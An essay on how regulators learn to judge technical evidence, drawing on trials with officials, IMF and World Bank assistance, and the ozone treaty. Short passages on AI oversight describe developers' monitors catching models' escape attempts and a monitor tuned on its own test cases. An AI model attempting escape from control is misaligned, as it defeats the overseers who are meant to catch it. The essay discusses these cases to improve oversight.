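The tablet accepted only coarse steps, which will have made some small changes look like none and others look too large.

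Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but apparently not as much as they should have. If studies differ only in size, one with ten times as many participants should get ten times the weight relative to the reader's prior belief. The Colombian study was 10.9 times the size of the Jamaican one, yet its relative weight was only 1.8 times as large. Suppose an official puts a weight of 30% on the Jamaican study and 70% on their prior belief. The Colombian study should then get about 82%, but at the rate Hjort and colleagues observed, it would get about 44%.

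The same mistake would matter when a regulator reads safety test results. A monitor that catches 49 of 50 escape attempts and one that catches 4,900 of 5,000 both score 98%. The first monitor's true rate could be as low as 90%, while the second's is almost certainly above 97%, at least for attempts of the kind tested. An official who treats the two results as nearly equal evidence gives a developer little reason to pay for the larger test.

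Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found something similar when they showed a hypothetical study to participants at a World Bank workshop. According to Hjort and colleagues, the median participant's belief moved halfway towards the study's result, and participants paid too little attention to how precise the estimate was. They also responded more to good news than to bad, which would be worrying in a regulator who relies on developers' reports. The Brazilian officials did not do this, so it may depend on the people or the subject.

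Disappointing results can also make officials less willing to run experiments. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) describes a large trial, conducted with the Illinois State Treasurer's Office, of incentives to open college savings accounts. The incentives did not work. Policymakers who saw the result became less optimistic about the policy and less keen on running experiments. Briscese and List have since planned a follow-up with state policymakers to explore whether worries about reputation and accountability play a part. A regulator that had approved a model could have the same worries when deciding whether to commission another test of it.

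### Teaching officials to weigh evidence

In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) tested whether officials can learn to judge evidence better. They ran the experiment at the academy that prepares Pakistan's elite civil servants. The paper calls the participants deputy ministers, but they had only recently entered the service, which admits about 200 people a year from the roughly 15,000 who sit the exam.

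A lottery gave each participant one of two books. *Mastering 'Metrics* explains how to tell cause from correlation, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book, served as the placebo. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two essays and discussed the book in a workshop. The best essays won vouchers, and the workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements. Performance at the academy helps determine officials' postings. Few of the donor-funded AI courses give officials comparable incentives to study.

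The trained officials scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on research methods and public policy exams four to six months later. The academy set these exams for its own purposes, so the result is much stronger evidence of learning than participants' own opinions. Trained officials were also willing to spend far more public money on randomised trials and about half as much on correlational studies. Their demand for senior colleagues' advice did not change.

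Participants then chose between two policies the government was considering, deworming children and building computer laboratories in schools. They chose again after reading a summary of a randomised study that estimated deworming's long-run labour-market benefit at 13%. Support for deworming rose from 40% to 80% among the trained officials. The change came from those who had expected a smaller benefit, as would be expected if they were responding to the estimate. Untrained officials who read the same summary did not shift towards deworming.

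The trained officials may have given the answer their teachers wanted. To guard against this, the researchers had suggested that participants choose the computer laboratories. But the course had taught the officials to trust randomised trials, and the summary described one. Economists and medical researchers have argued for years about deworming's long-run effects, so following a single favourable study was not obviously the wiser choice.

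The statistics also warrant caution. The participants came from a single year's intake, so the groups were small. The registry entry, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), covers this experiment and a second one. It dates from December 2022, 16 months after the working paper reported the first experiment's results, so it cannot show which comparisons the team had planned in advance.

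For frontier AI, the course would need different content. Much of what people know about dangerous models comes from red-teaming, incident reports and tests of single systems, and hardly any from randomised trials. An official who had learned to trust only randomised trials might dismiss a good account of how a model escaped. Officials could still learn to ask what evidence supports a claim, given several weeks and a reason to work at it.

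### Teaching officials about AI, and giving them AI

The same team later taught Pakistani officials about AI. Their registered plan, *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), divided 300 officials equally into three groups. One would learn about the benefits of AI for policy, another about its harms, and the third would get no training. *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) appears to report on the same project. AI workshops made officials more willing to adopt the technology and led them to put more money into digitisation. Training in what the researchers call AI fairness activism reduced both. Citizens on an online platform gave higher ratings to officials who had attended the AI workshops, especially for handling land disputes, and lower ratings to those who had taken the fairness training.

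Officials' spending moved toward what they had been taught, which gives some support to the fear that whoever pays for a course can influence policy. The results do not show which officials made better decisions, since cutting money for a biased benefits system would be wise but cutting it for land records might not be. Citizens' ratings also fell, which is a warning to anyone who teaches about frontier risks, because officials who hear mainly about dangers may avoid useful technology.

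AI systems might also help officials directly with technical material. For the largest recent trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

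Judges who received specific training used the assistant four times as much as those who took the general course. Courts with more of the specifically trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 6.3%, or 1,848 cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed does not seem to have made the decisions worse.

The chat logs are more relevant to regulators than the number of cases. Trained judges used the assistant more for summarising and improving text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot. A regulator's staff could use a similar tool to find the relevant forty pages in a developer's 9,000-page submission, then read those pages themselves. Asking it whether the developer's safeguards are adequate would be much riskier, because an official with no technical training may not recognise a bad answer about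 model evaluation, whereas a judge knows enough law to catch many of the assistant's mistakes. The assistant might also run on a model made by the developer under review.

An experiment could measure how well officials without technical expertise do with an AI assistant. In the nearest one, Keenan, Koo and colleagues compared human and ChatGPT summaries of a research paper, but their subjects were a non-technical online audience rather than officials.

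### When a developer disputes the evidence

The Brazilian mayors faced an easy decision because several studies agreed that reminder letters work, the letters cost little, and nobody had much reason to campaign against them. Hjort and colleagues chose the policy partly for these reasons, and say that information may have less effect where a policy is expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive. Restricting a frontier model can be all three, and the evidence about the model's risks is less settled than the evidence on reminder letters.

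More importantly, no mayor heard anyone dispute the evidence. A regulator that questions a developer's monitor can expect a reply from engineers who know the system far better than its staff do, and perhaps from lawyers. None of these experiments tested whether officials would still accept the evidence after a skilled rebuttal. A second adviser with opposing interests could help, but only if the regulator can follow the argument.

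Regulators may be more likely to read technical evidence than these results suggest, because someone whose job is to assess a safety report has to read it. Most legislators can ignore an email about AI, and a mayor can skip a session on tax letters. But acting on the evidence may be harder for a regulator, who needs a legal basis and has to defend the decision in court, than for a mayor, who can start sending letters next month.

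An experiment could add the missing opponent, a developer who defends its own report. Researchers might give supervisory staff a report from a fictional developer that contains a known flaw, such as a monitor tuned on the same cases used to test it. Half the staff would first take a short course on evaluations. Everyone would write questions to the developer, receive a polished reply that avoids the problem, and decide whether to accept it. The researchers could then count how many people found the flaw and how many still pressed the point after the reply.

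The main obstacle is that there are too few regulators. Even if all 71 or so staff of the EU AI Office's two enforcement units took part, a trial with two groups of 35 could reliably detect only a difference of about 33 percentage points or more. Detecting an effect as small as the one in Brazil would take more than 300 people in each group. Researchers would have to recruit from many authorities, perhaps including the 130 financial authorities in the Cambridge survey.

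## Evaluations of technical assistance: what training and advisers left behind

Experiments with officials mostly test a single session or course. Technical assistance, which is expert help from an outside organisation to a public body, often lasts for years, and evaluators have sometimes returned to see which effects remained. Much of the best-documented assistance comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which advise ministries, tax offices and bank supervisors. This assistance did not concern frontier AI, but bank supervisors, like AI regulators, have to question reports from companies that know their own business better than officials do.

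### How help arrives and who judges it

A resident adviser works inside an agency for months or years. Visiting experts make short trips to study a problem and recommend changes, and some return several times. A course trains officials together, away from their desks. Twinning pairs an agency with a similar one abroad, so that bank supervisors, for example, learn from other bank supervisors.

The EU uses twinning to prepare candidate countries for membership. The IMF planned to expand its own version, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Key Findings* reports that these attachments remained uncommon, though participants valued them highly. Their praise shows only how they felt about the attachments, so twinning's lasting effects are unclear.

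Evaluators can test trainees before and after a course, survey them later, interview their managers, or ask project staff to rate how far they met their goals. Ratings depend a lot on who gives them. In 1999, the IMF's internal auditors sent questionnaires on 100 randomly chosen projects to IMF departments and to the countries that had received the help. Among respondents in those countries, 54% thought their government had fully carried out at least a significant number of the recommendations, compared with 22% of IMF respondents, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The 1999 Fund-Wide TA Evaluation*. The auditors judged the impact less than satisfactory in about a third of projects. When asked for one example of a project with a major and lasting effect, 45% of respondents gave none.

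### Why the effect is hard to isolate

If a country's banks become safer in the five years after an adviser arrives, the advice may have helped, but so may the conditions of an IMF loan, another donor's computers or a change of government. Waiting longer does not make the cause easier to identify, as the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Measuring the Effectiveness of TA* explains. Young officials who learn from an adviser may lead a reform many years later, but by then much else has changed. An evaluator who looks early, however, sees little more than new manuals and trained staff.

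Comparing countries that received help with those that did not is also misleading. The IMF gives more help to countries that have certain of its loan programmes or are emerging from conflict, according to the IMF's *Independent Evaluation Office Announces Release of Report on the Evaluation of Technical Assistance* (2005). These countries differ from the rest in many ways that affect their banks.

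Good assistance can make the figures look worse. A supervisor who learns to identify bad loans will find more of them. Likewise, an AI regulator whose staff learn to recognise safety incidents will record more of them, even if the models are becoming safer.

The IMF's evaluators therefore recommend tracking separately whether an agency's staff have gained skills, whether they use them, and whether the economy benefits. These measures correspond roughly to learning, behaviour and results on Kirkpatrick's scale.

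### Learning that did not reach the workplace

The World Bank spent about $720 million a year on training in the decade before its evaluators published the first study of what that training achieved. *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008) draws on a survey of 548 trainees in six countries and a review of 37 training programmes in four. Some courses were part of larger projects, and others came from the World Bank Institute, a separate training unit.

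| Kirkpatrick level | What the evaluators reported |
| --- | --- |
| Reaction | Over 90% of trainees found their course interesting and the lecturers good |
| Learning | In 45 of the Institute's courses, average test scores rose from 43% to 53%; 22% of the courses produced no statistically significant gain |
| Behaviour | 60% of trainees on project courses and 50% on the Institute's courses said key parts of their work had improved substantially |
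| Results | Of 21 programmes that the evaluators could rate for impact, 11 were good, 3 medium and 7 poor |

Most trainees whose work changed little had still learned something. Of the 45% who reported less than a substantial effect on their main duties, only 8% said this was because they had not gained new knowledge. Over a third said the course was not relevant to those duties. Others lacked the means or a reason to apply what they had learned. In Burkina Faso, for instance, personnel managers learned to assess civil servants' performance long before the government decided to introduce such assessments.

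The World Bank's management disputed the evidence. Only 23% of the people the evaluators contacted answered the survey, and 11% in Mexico. Trainees who found a use for their course may have been more willing to reply, in which case the true figures for behaviour would be lower. Management also objected that some courses aim only to inform officials about their options and shouldn't be expected to produce measurable changes at work. That objection is reasonable for a general talk on AI, but less so for a course meant to help regulators question a developer.

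Two courses in one Bangladeshi export project had very different results. One was meant to teach Tariff Commission staff to analyse trade policy. The foreign consulting firm that ran it taught mostly theory, consulted the commission too little about its needs, and gave staff too little help afterwards. The commission's leaders also changed often and were not committed to reform. The evaluators rated the course's effect on the commission's work as poor.

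Customs staff took a course on using new software, with plenty of practical exercises. UN consultants then supported them in the office for two years and agreed to help remotely for as long as customs used the software. The course got a good rating.

The World Bank's evaluators attributed much of the difference to course design and the agencies' commitment, but they acknowledged that the customs software was also easier to learn. A better course would probably have helped the Tariff Commission, but we can't tell how much. Judging a developer's safety test is more like analysing trade policy than operating customs software.

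### Skills that agencies did not use

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reached a similar conclusion in 2005. Its evaluators visited Cambodia, Honduras, Niger, Ukraine, Yemen and Zambia or studied records of the assistance given there, and interviewed officials, donors and IMF staff. Agencies had generally become more skilled, but their use of those skills varied widely, often because of political interference or a lack of support from above. The office also found signs that resistance from vested interests may grow as an agency improves. For example, once a supervisor can interpret a bank's accounts, the bank's owners may feel threatened and turn to friends in the ministry for help.

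Cambodia allows an unusually close comparison because the IMF gave similar amounts of help in two areas between the 1999 and 2003 financial years, with 1,679 person-days on banking and 1,611 on tax and customs. In banking, the central bank's leaders made the case for reform to ministers and parliament. A relicensing programme cut the number of banks from 31 to 17, and deposits then grew. In customs, officials continued to take unofficial payments, and organised smugglers opposed the changes. Tax revenue fell from 7.8% of national income in 2001 to 7.3% in 2003.

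The amount of help cannot explain this difference. Leadership probably explains some of it, but the central bank also had better-paid and better-qualified staff, who seldom left. The tax and customs departments didn't have enough computers to follow some of the advice.

A later evaluation, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Assessment of IMF Capacity Development, 2012–2020*, examined 19 countries, along with surveys and the IMF's own project ratings. Among respondents from countries that had received a lot of help, 93% agreed that IMF projects achieved their near-term goals. But according to the ratings, completed projects had largely or fully achieved only 55% of their intended outcomes.

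The two figures may both be right, because an official can value an adviser whose project fell short. The ratings are also incomplete, and the evaluators thought their country studies suggested somewhat more success. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IEO Releases Evaluation of IMF Capacity Development* (2022) describes the help as "relevant, valued, and effective". But the evaluators also found that the IMF does not systematically check its long-term effects. Outsiders can rarely check these effects either, because the IMF had published on average only 5.4% of its technical assistance reports on the 19 countries.

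On a four-point scale, 14 projects on financial supervision and regulation averaged 2.31, slightly below the average of 2.50 for all 160 projects in the calculation. The difference is too small, and based on too few projects, to prove that supervisors are harder to help, but it gives no reason to expect that they are easier to help.

### Advisers who do the job themselves

In the early years of development aid, foreign experts filled posts in public administration until enough local people had the education to replace them. Donors tried to speed this up by pairing each expert with a local counterpart who would learn on the job, as Norad's *Technical cooperation in transition* describes. In *Rethinking technical cooperation*, a 1993 study of Africa for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the economist Elliot Berg argued that advisers often substituted for local staff instead of preparing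 them to take over. UNDP later said the book helped spark the debate about whether aid is effective.

This could happen without anyone intending it. An adviser with a report due in June will finish sooner alone than with a beginner. The ministry gets skilled work at little cost, so it has less reason to recruit. If the counterpart does learn the job, a private bank may offer a better salary. The donor can count the finished report as a success.

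Cambodia's central bank succeeded with bank reform but still fits part of Berg's argument. Its staff had become more capable but seemed reluctant to try anything new without IMF guidance, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office called the bank a technical assistance "addict". The 1999 auditors likewise found that visiting teams of IMF staff were generally more likely to succeed than long-term experts.

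The 2005 case studies did not support a general preference for short visits. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Process of TA Delivery* describes a resident tax adviser in Niger who put a lot of effort into training. One senior official credited him with an increase in tax from large companies. This is one person's opinion, but a plausible reason for the success is that the tax department's senior staff had helped define his task and agreed how to track progress before he started. In Yemen, a visiting expert trained bank supervisors and helped them write their manuals. The central bank assigned particular employees to work with him so that someone would continue the work between visits.

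An adviser's duties therefore seem to matter more than the length of the stay. A resident adviser hired to clear a backlog will probably clear it, but one whose contract requires two employees to be doing the work without help by the time the adviser leaves has a reason to teach them.

Some critics blamed the donors' habits. Fukuda-Parr (1995), in *Redefining Technical Cooperation*, complained that agencies had come to treat their usual ways of delivering technical cooperation as its purpose. Mark Malloch Brown, the head of UNDP, called for recipients to choose what expertise they get and from where (UN News, *Technical cooperation must be reformed, says head of UN development agency*, 2001). Similar complaints persisted in 2014, when the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO technical assistance review reveals outstanding issues* quoted IMF evaluators on the perception that the IMF's own priorities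 had too much influence on its assistance.

AI fellowships can create the same temptation, because an office with a free specialist can postpone hiring its own. This substitution is sometimes worthwhile. If a developer reports a dangerous fault this week, a borrowed evaluator who understands the report is more useful than an employee who will understand it in two years. But donors should not describe lending an expert as capacity building.

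### Rules that nobody can enforce

A government can also import only an institution's appearance. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) calls this isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation adopts forms that work elsewhere and these conceal its inability to do the job. The term comes from biology, where a harmless animal may gain protection by resembling a dangerous one. A later book chapter, *Looking like a state* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock), describes the result as "looks like" substituting for "does".

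The argument is mainly about incentives. Donors can see and reward a new law or agency more easily than better daily work. If copying a recognised model brings money and approval, managers have little reason to risk changing how their staff behave. The organisation then falls into a "capability trap", in which constant reform hides a lack of progress.

Donors can make matters worse by giving a new agency too much to do too soon, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. A weak agency that has to carry out a complicated law fails publicly, loses support and has less chance to learn from simpler cases.

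Assistance to bank supervisors in Ukraine followed part of this pattern. Resident IMF experts were helping to restructure and close banks, which caused tension with officials. As this work became less welcome, the experts ended up helping with laws and regulations instead. New regulations may well have been useful, but a country can adopt them without closing failing banks.

In Honduras, the IMF provided 884 person-days of help with bank supervision over about five years. Congress passed four important laws, on the central bank, the supervisory authority, deposit insurance and banking institutions. Yet enforcement appeared much weaker than the rules, because flaws in the courts and the legal framework undermined the supervisors' power to impose sanctions.

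Pretence does not fully explain the Honduran case, however. Under a new government, the supervisors set banks deadlines for compliance and pushed for the laws themselves. A donor who looks only at an agency's unenforceable rules cannot tell whether its leaders want only the appearance of reform or are sincere but blocked by another institution.

The IMF's project ratings are consistent with the idea that writing rules is easier than using them. Projects to reform financial and fiscal law averaged 3.13 out of 4, compared with 2.31 for financial supervision and 1.50 for managing financial crises. This is weak evidence, because each average covers only 9 to 14 projects and some projects may have had harder goals than others.

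A country could easily repeat the pattern with AI. Suppose its parliament copies the EU AI Act's duties for frontier developers and assigns them to a telecommunications regulator with no model evaluators. An international index records that the country requires incident reports and has a regulator with legal powers. A developer then reports that its monitor caught 98% of escape attempts. The regulator files the report without questioning it, because nobody there knows what to ask. If parliament responds to the next scandal by adding more duties, the regulator will fall further behind.

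Pritchett and colleagues accept some borrowing. A vaccine works in much the same way everywhere, and the tools for stopping hyperinflation are limited in number. Some AI measures can also be borrowed. A bank regulator can copy, with few changes, a deadline for repairing dangerous software flaws, but it cannot copy the judgement needed to decide whether to accept a bank's excuse for missing the deadline.

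A weakness of their account is that an agency merely imitating a regulator can look exactly like a real one in its first year. Legal powers often have to come before staff, because a government will not pay evaluators to use powers that don't exist. The EU AI Office, for example, had large responsibilities well before it had enough people. The difference between an imitation and a real regulator should become visible when the agency faces its first difficult case, or if it never gets the budget for new staff.

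Pritchett and colleagues estimate that countries like Haiti or Liberia will take many decades to reach even India's level of administrative capability. That estimate is for whole states, but a single agency can do much better than the rest of its government. Cambodia's central bank did so even though evaluators described much of the country's civil service as dysfunctional. A small AI unit might do the same if its government pays and protects it.

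### Programmes that lasted

Technical assistance has had lasting effects in some countries. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office compared Georgia with Sri Lanka, which both received a lot of advice and had IMF loan programmes for most of the period from 2012 to 2020. Both made progress while the programmes ran, but the loan conditions had evidently produced compliance without commitment. Afterwards Georgia continued with the agreed reforms, while Sri Lanka reversed those that its own officials had never really supported.

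A country's commitment can change, however, so donors who judge it only by its past may miss a chance to help. Jamaica had a poor record of following IMF advice until about a decade before the evaluation. Then its government and the IMF agreed on what needed doing, and the country improved its tax administration and adopted rules to control its budget.

In Bangladesh, the central bank used a partnership with the World Bank Institute to set up a policy analysis unit, which produced high-quality work. The bank's governor strongly supported it. Advisers supplemented the courses, and a related project paid for equipment and salaries. Together this was far more than a three-day workshop. Help to post-communist central banks also ran for years, as did the networks of ozone officers.

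Moldova received useful help too, but its public bodies had trouble paying, motivating and keeping staff. Much of the new capacity disappeared over time, and the IMF had to provide some of the same help again.

None of these cases proves how much the advisers contributed. Georgia's government wanted reform, so it might have achieved much of it alone. But a government that wants to supervise banks well may not know how, and Georgian officials considered the IMF's help better than what other providers offered. Most likely, assistance speeds up change at agencies that already want it and does little for the others.

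### Conditions for lasting capacity

The same conditions appear in evaluation after evaluation, but the evidence for them is not equally good.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority and resources to use the skill | Honduras's courts; Burkina Faso's personnel managers; Cambodia's missing computers | Strong evidence that their absence prevents use |
| Teaching aimed at a specific task | World Bank survey; the randomised trial with Pakistani judges | Fairly strong |
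| Local demand | All the IMF and World Bank evaluations; Georgia and Sri Lanka | Moderate |
| Keeping trained staff | Moldova; Honduras; Cambodia's central bank | Moderate, from a few cases |
| Follow-up after the course or visit | Bangladesh's two courses; some IMF project data | Suggestive |

The evidence on authority and resources is strong because the obstacle is visible without a comparison group. Customs officers without computers cannot use a computer system, however well they learned it. A donor can therefore predict some failures before spending anything, though this doesn't show that equipment or legal power would be enough.

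The evidence for targeted training comes partly from trainees' own explanations, which could be wrong. The trial of an AI assistant in Pakistan's courts is better evidence, because judges given specific training used the tool much more than those given general training. This favours having regulators practise on real developers' reports over giving them a general introduction to AI.

Evaluators mention local demand more often than any other factor, but they usually judge it after they know how the project ended, so they may call a government committed because its reform succeeded. The comparison between Georgia and Sri Lanka is stronger evidence, because the two governments behaved alike under the loan programmes and differed when the pressure stopped. But there too, the evaluators chose the label "ownership" afterwards.

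Permanent staff, like fellows, take their skills with them when they leave. In Honduras, low salaries and personnel changes with each election kept agencies from building a stable group of professionals. But agencies that keep their staff also tend to have better pay and management, so retention alone may not explain their success.

The effect of follow-up is also hard to isolate. Bangladesh's customs service had two years of support, but it also had committed managers and an easier subject. The World Bank's evaluators found adequate follow-up in only half of the 29 project programmes they examined, and in two of the Institute's eight. A donor could test the value of follow-up at low cost by randomly choosing which regulators receive six months of calls with an evaluator after a course.

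Donors could measure demand better by asking for a commitment in advance. For complex assistance lasting several years, the 2005 evaluation recommended written agreements setting out benchmarks, resources and any laws the government needed to pass. In 2022, the evaluators found that the IMF still did not require recipients to approve an adviser's terms of reference. Before sending someone to an AI regulator, a donor could ask it to name two permanent employees who will work with the adviser, and to show that it has the legal power to demand the documents those employees will learn to read.

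## Historical case: ozone protection

Knowledge about ozone depletion spread in two stages. Researchers first convinced a few powerful governments and companies in rich countries that there was a problem, which led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. After 1990, international bodies passed what officials needed to know to countries with little expertise of their own. Donors have paid developing countries to protect the ozone layer for more than 35 years, far longer than most technical assistance lasts.

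### From a scientific paper to a treaty

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, shields the earth from dangerous levels of ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics factories, partly because they don't burn and are barely toxic. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and found that nearly all those ever released were still there, but he assumed they were harmless.

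In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where chlorine from them turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, the reaction doesn't use it up, and a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) traces what happened next, mainly at DuPont, an American company that then had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs.

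| Date | State of the science | What governments and companies did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–75 | An untested theory | DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat; Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays |
| About 1980 | The US National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16% loss of ozone | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on uses other than sprays |
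| 1982–83 | The Academy lowered its estimate to 2–4% | Pressure for new rules faded; DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes |
| 1985–86 | British scientists found a "hole" over Antarctica, but experts disputed its cause | DuPont backed international limits |
| September 1987 | The cause of the hole was still unproven | Governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by 2000 |
| March 1988 | An expert panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere | DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs |

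Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Very soon afterwards, measurements from aircraft over Antarctica linked the ozone loss to chlorine. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) also describes major changes in scientific understanding after the treaty.

The Academy lowered its estimates although this weakened the case for regulation, which is some evidence for Haas's view of experts.

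### What the expert network did

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers played a primary role in ozone protection. Its members gathered information and passed it to governments and CFC makers. They also persuaded individuals and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. In Haas's view, this affected the timing and strictness of the rules. Most importantly, the community influenced the US government and DuPont, whose choices then changed the situation for other governments and companies.

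UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* names 14 people whom Haas counts as members of this community. They include Molina, Rowland, and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, who helped discover the ozone hole. The list also includes Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Some of the people making the decisions therefore belonged to the scientists' network, so the scientists didn't have to persuade a distant bureaucracy.

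This makes Haas's account harder to test. If the head of the EPA is a member, the network influenced the EPA almost by definition. A better test would be whether Thomas and Benedick changed their minds after hearing from the scientists.

Haas drew on more than 35 interviews, held from 1988 to 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and on files from UNEP and the US State Department. The files are valuable because officials wrote them at the time, whereas the interviews took place after the treaty had succeeded, when people had reason to exaggerate their part in it. Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that the ozone story illustrates the critical role scientists can play, but as a member of the network he isn't an independent witness.

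Haas's notes also show why officials needed the experts. Scientists knew of at least 192 chemical reactions in the stratosphere and 48 processes driven by light, but most computer models included no more than about 150 of them. The models were also very sensitive to assumptions about future emissions. Assuming that CFC emissions would grow by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2% raised the predicted effects on public health by 90%. Officials could not check the chemistry themselves, but they could ask which growth rate the modellers had used and why.

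### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont resisted most CFC regulation for a decade, then supported international limits in September 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, think profit was one of the main reasons for the change.

When Americans stopped buying CFC sprays in the 1970s, American CFC factories were left with too much capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than ten years. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that while CFCs remained on sale. DuPont needed governments to ban CFCs worldwide, because a ban in the United States alone would have favoured its European rivals. It also had little to lose, since CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005).

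But profit does not explain the timing. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but dropped them when the science looked less alarming. In June 1986, two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review using models similar to those in an international assessment. They found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and managers accepted their conclusion that production should not grow.

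McFarland was also the only industry member of the panel that reported in March 1988. The panel found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Within a week, DuPont's senior managers agreed to stop making CFCs. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical of this, since the company had been preparing to switch to substitutes for two years.

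Falkner accepts that the science mattered but points out that the panel's report did not require any particular response. Most of the industries that used CFCs continued to defend the 1987 limits. European producers had also seen the evidence in 1986, but they still had a large market for CFC sprays and accepted only limits that would let production grow somewhat.

The most plausible explanation combines the two accounts. DuPont concluded from the science that regulation was coming, and substitutes gave it a way to profit from it. The scientific findings were governments' only reason to create a market for substitutes, though the fight over regulation might have lasted longer if no substitutes had been available.

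### Publicity, framing and a single assessment

Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, doubts that agreement among scientists drove the treaty. He gives more weight to public concern, which campaigners and outspoken scientists worked to increase. American embassies lobbied other governments, and American scientists went abroad to make the case. American environmentalists were so effective in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

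Grundmann also counted newspaper articles. In the weeks before the treaty, the New York Times published eight on the subject and the German press only two. This is weak evidence that publicity drove policy, because West Germany had ambitious goals despite the sparse coverage. By May 1987, Nature was already reporting that the country wanted to eliminate CFCs by 2000.

Framing may have mattered as much as the amount of coverage. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that a frightening "hole" drew attention that a "decreasing trend" could not have. EPA officials talked about chlorine accumulating in the atmosphere and said only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop it. This was easier for a minister to grasp than a disputed forecast of ozone loss a century later. Karen Litfin, a political scientist whom Falkner quotes, attributes the later, stricter versions of the treaty mainly to observations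 of unprecedented ozone loss and rapid progress on alternatives.

In the early 1980s, six bodies, including NASA, UNEP and the British government, had each commissioned an assessment of ozone science. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist on Haas's list, told Grundmann that industry concentrated on the differences between the assessments. Watson persuaded researchers from many countries to write a single assessment, first published in 1986.

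A joint text is very useful to a regulator without scientists, because the regulator no longer has to choose between six reports. But it may hide real disagreement, as critics say the "broad consensus" of the UN's AI panel does.

### Chemicals that took longer to remove

Methyl bromide also destroys ozone, but it was phased out more slowly than CFCs, which suggests that scientific agreement alone was not enough. Farmers and shippers use it to kill pests in soil, stored goods and cargo under quarantine. Governments brought it under the treaty in 1992, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Industrial countries had agreed to end most CFC use by 1996, but delegates were still discussing methyl bromide's use and production at a meeting described in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–16 July 2022* (2022).

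The same treaty and expert panels covered both chemicals, so they can't explain the difference. Methyl bromide's many users probably found it harder to replace, and no company seems to have had a profitable substitute to sell, as DuPont did. But the science was also less simple, because burning vegetation releases methyl bromide too. The contrast therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that substitutes matter.

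Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are a better test of the role of profit, because many of the companies that made CFCs also made HCFCs. Chemical makers sold HCFCs as a less harmful replacement for CFCs, and then had investments to protect. DuPont used new scientific findings to urge a faster end to CFCs while telling Congress that many HCFCs were absolutely necessary for the transition. In 1990 governments set only a voluntary deadline of 2040 for phasing out HCFCs. By 1995 they had agreed on a 2020 deadline for industrial countries, with ten more years for servicing old equipment.

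### Expert panels with industry members

The Montreal Protocol has three assessment panels, covering atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. They produce major reports every four years, which IISD describes as the foundation for negotiations. Unlike the UN's AI panel, the ozone panels advise governments that already have a treaty to revise.

The technology panel's main job was to tell governments how fast they could phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1989, it reported that countries could cut more than 95% of their use of the five controlled CFCs by 2000. In 1991, it said they could eliminate virtually all CFCs between 1995 and 1997. Governments then moved the CFC phase-out deadline for industrial countries from 2000 to 1996.

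Much of this knowledge came from companies. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they invited industry experts to join the panel. Members had to act as technical experts, not as representatives of their employers. According to Falkner, the 1989 report confirmed what industry insiders had known for some time. The information was still new and useful to a regulator with no industrial chemists.

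The arrangement carried a risk of information capture. In 1995, the panel found that ending HCFC use by 2015 was technically feasible but would cost too much, because existing equipment would last beyond that year. Governments chose a later date, and Greenpeace complained that they had put industry's needs first. The panel may have been right about the costs, but some of the companies with the best information also had the most to gain from delay.

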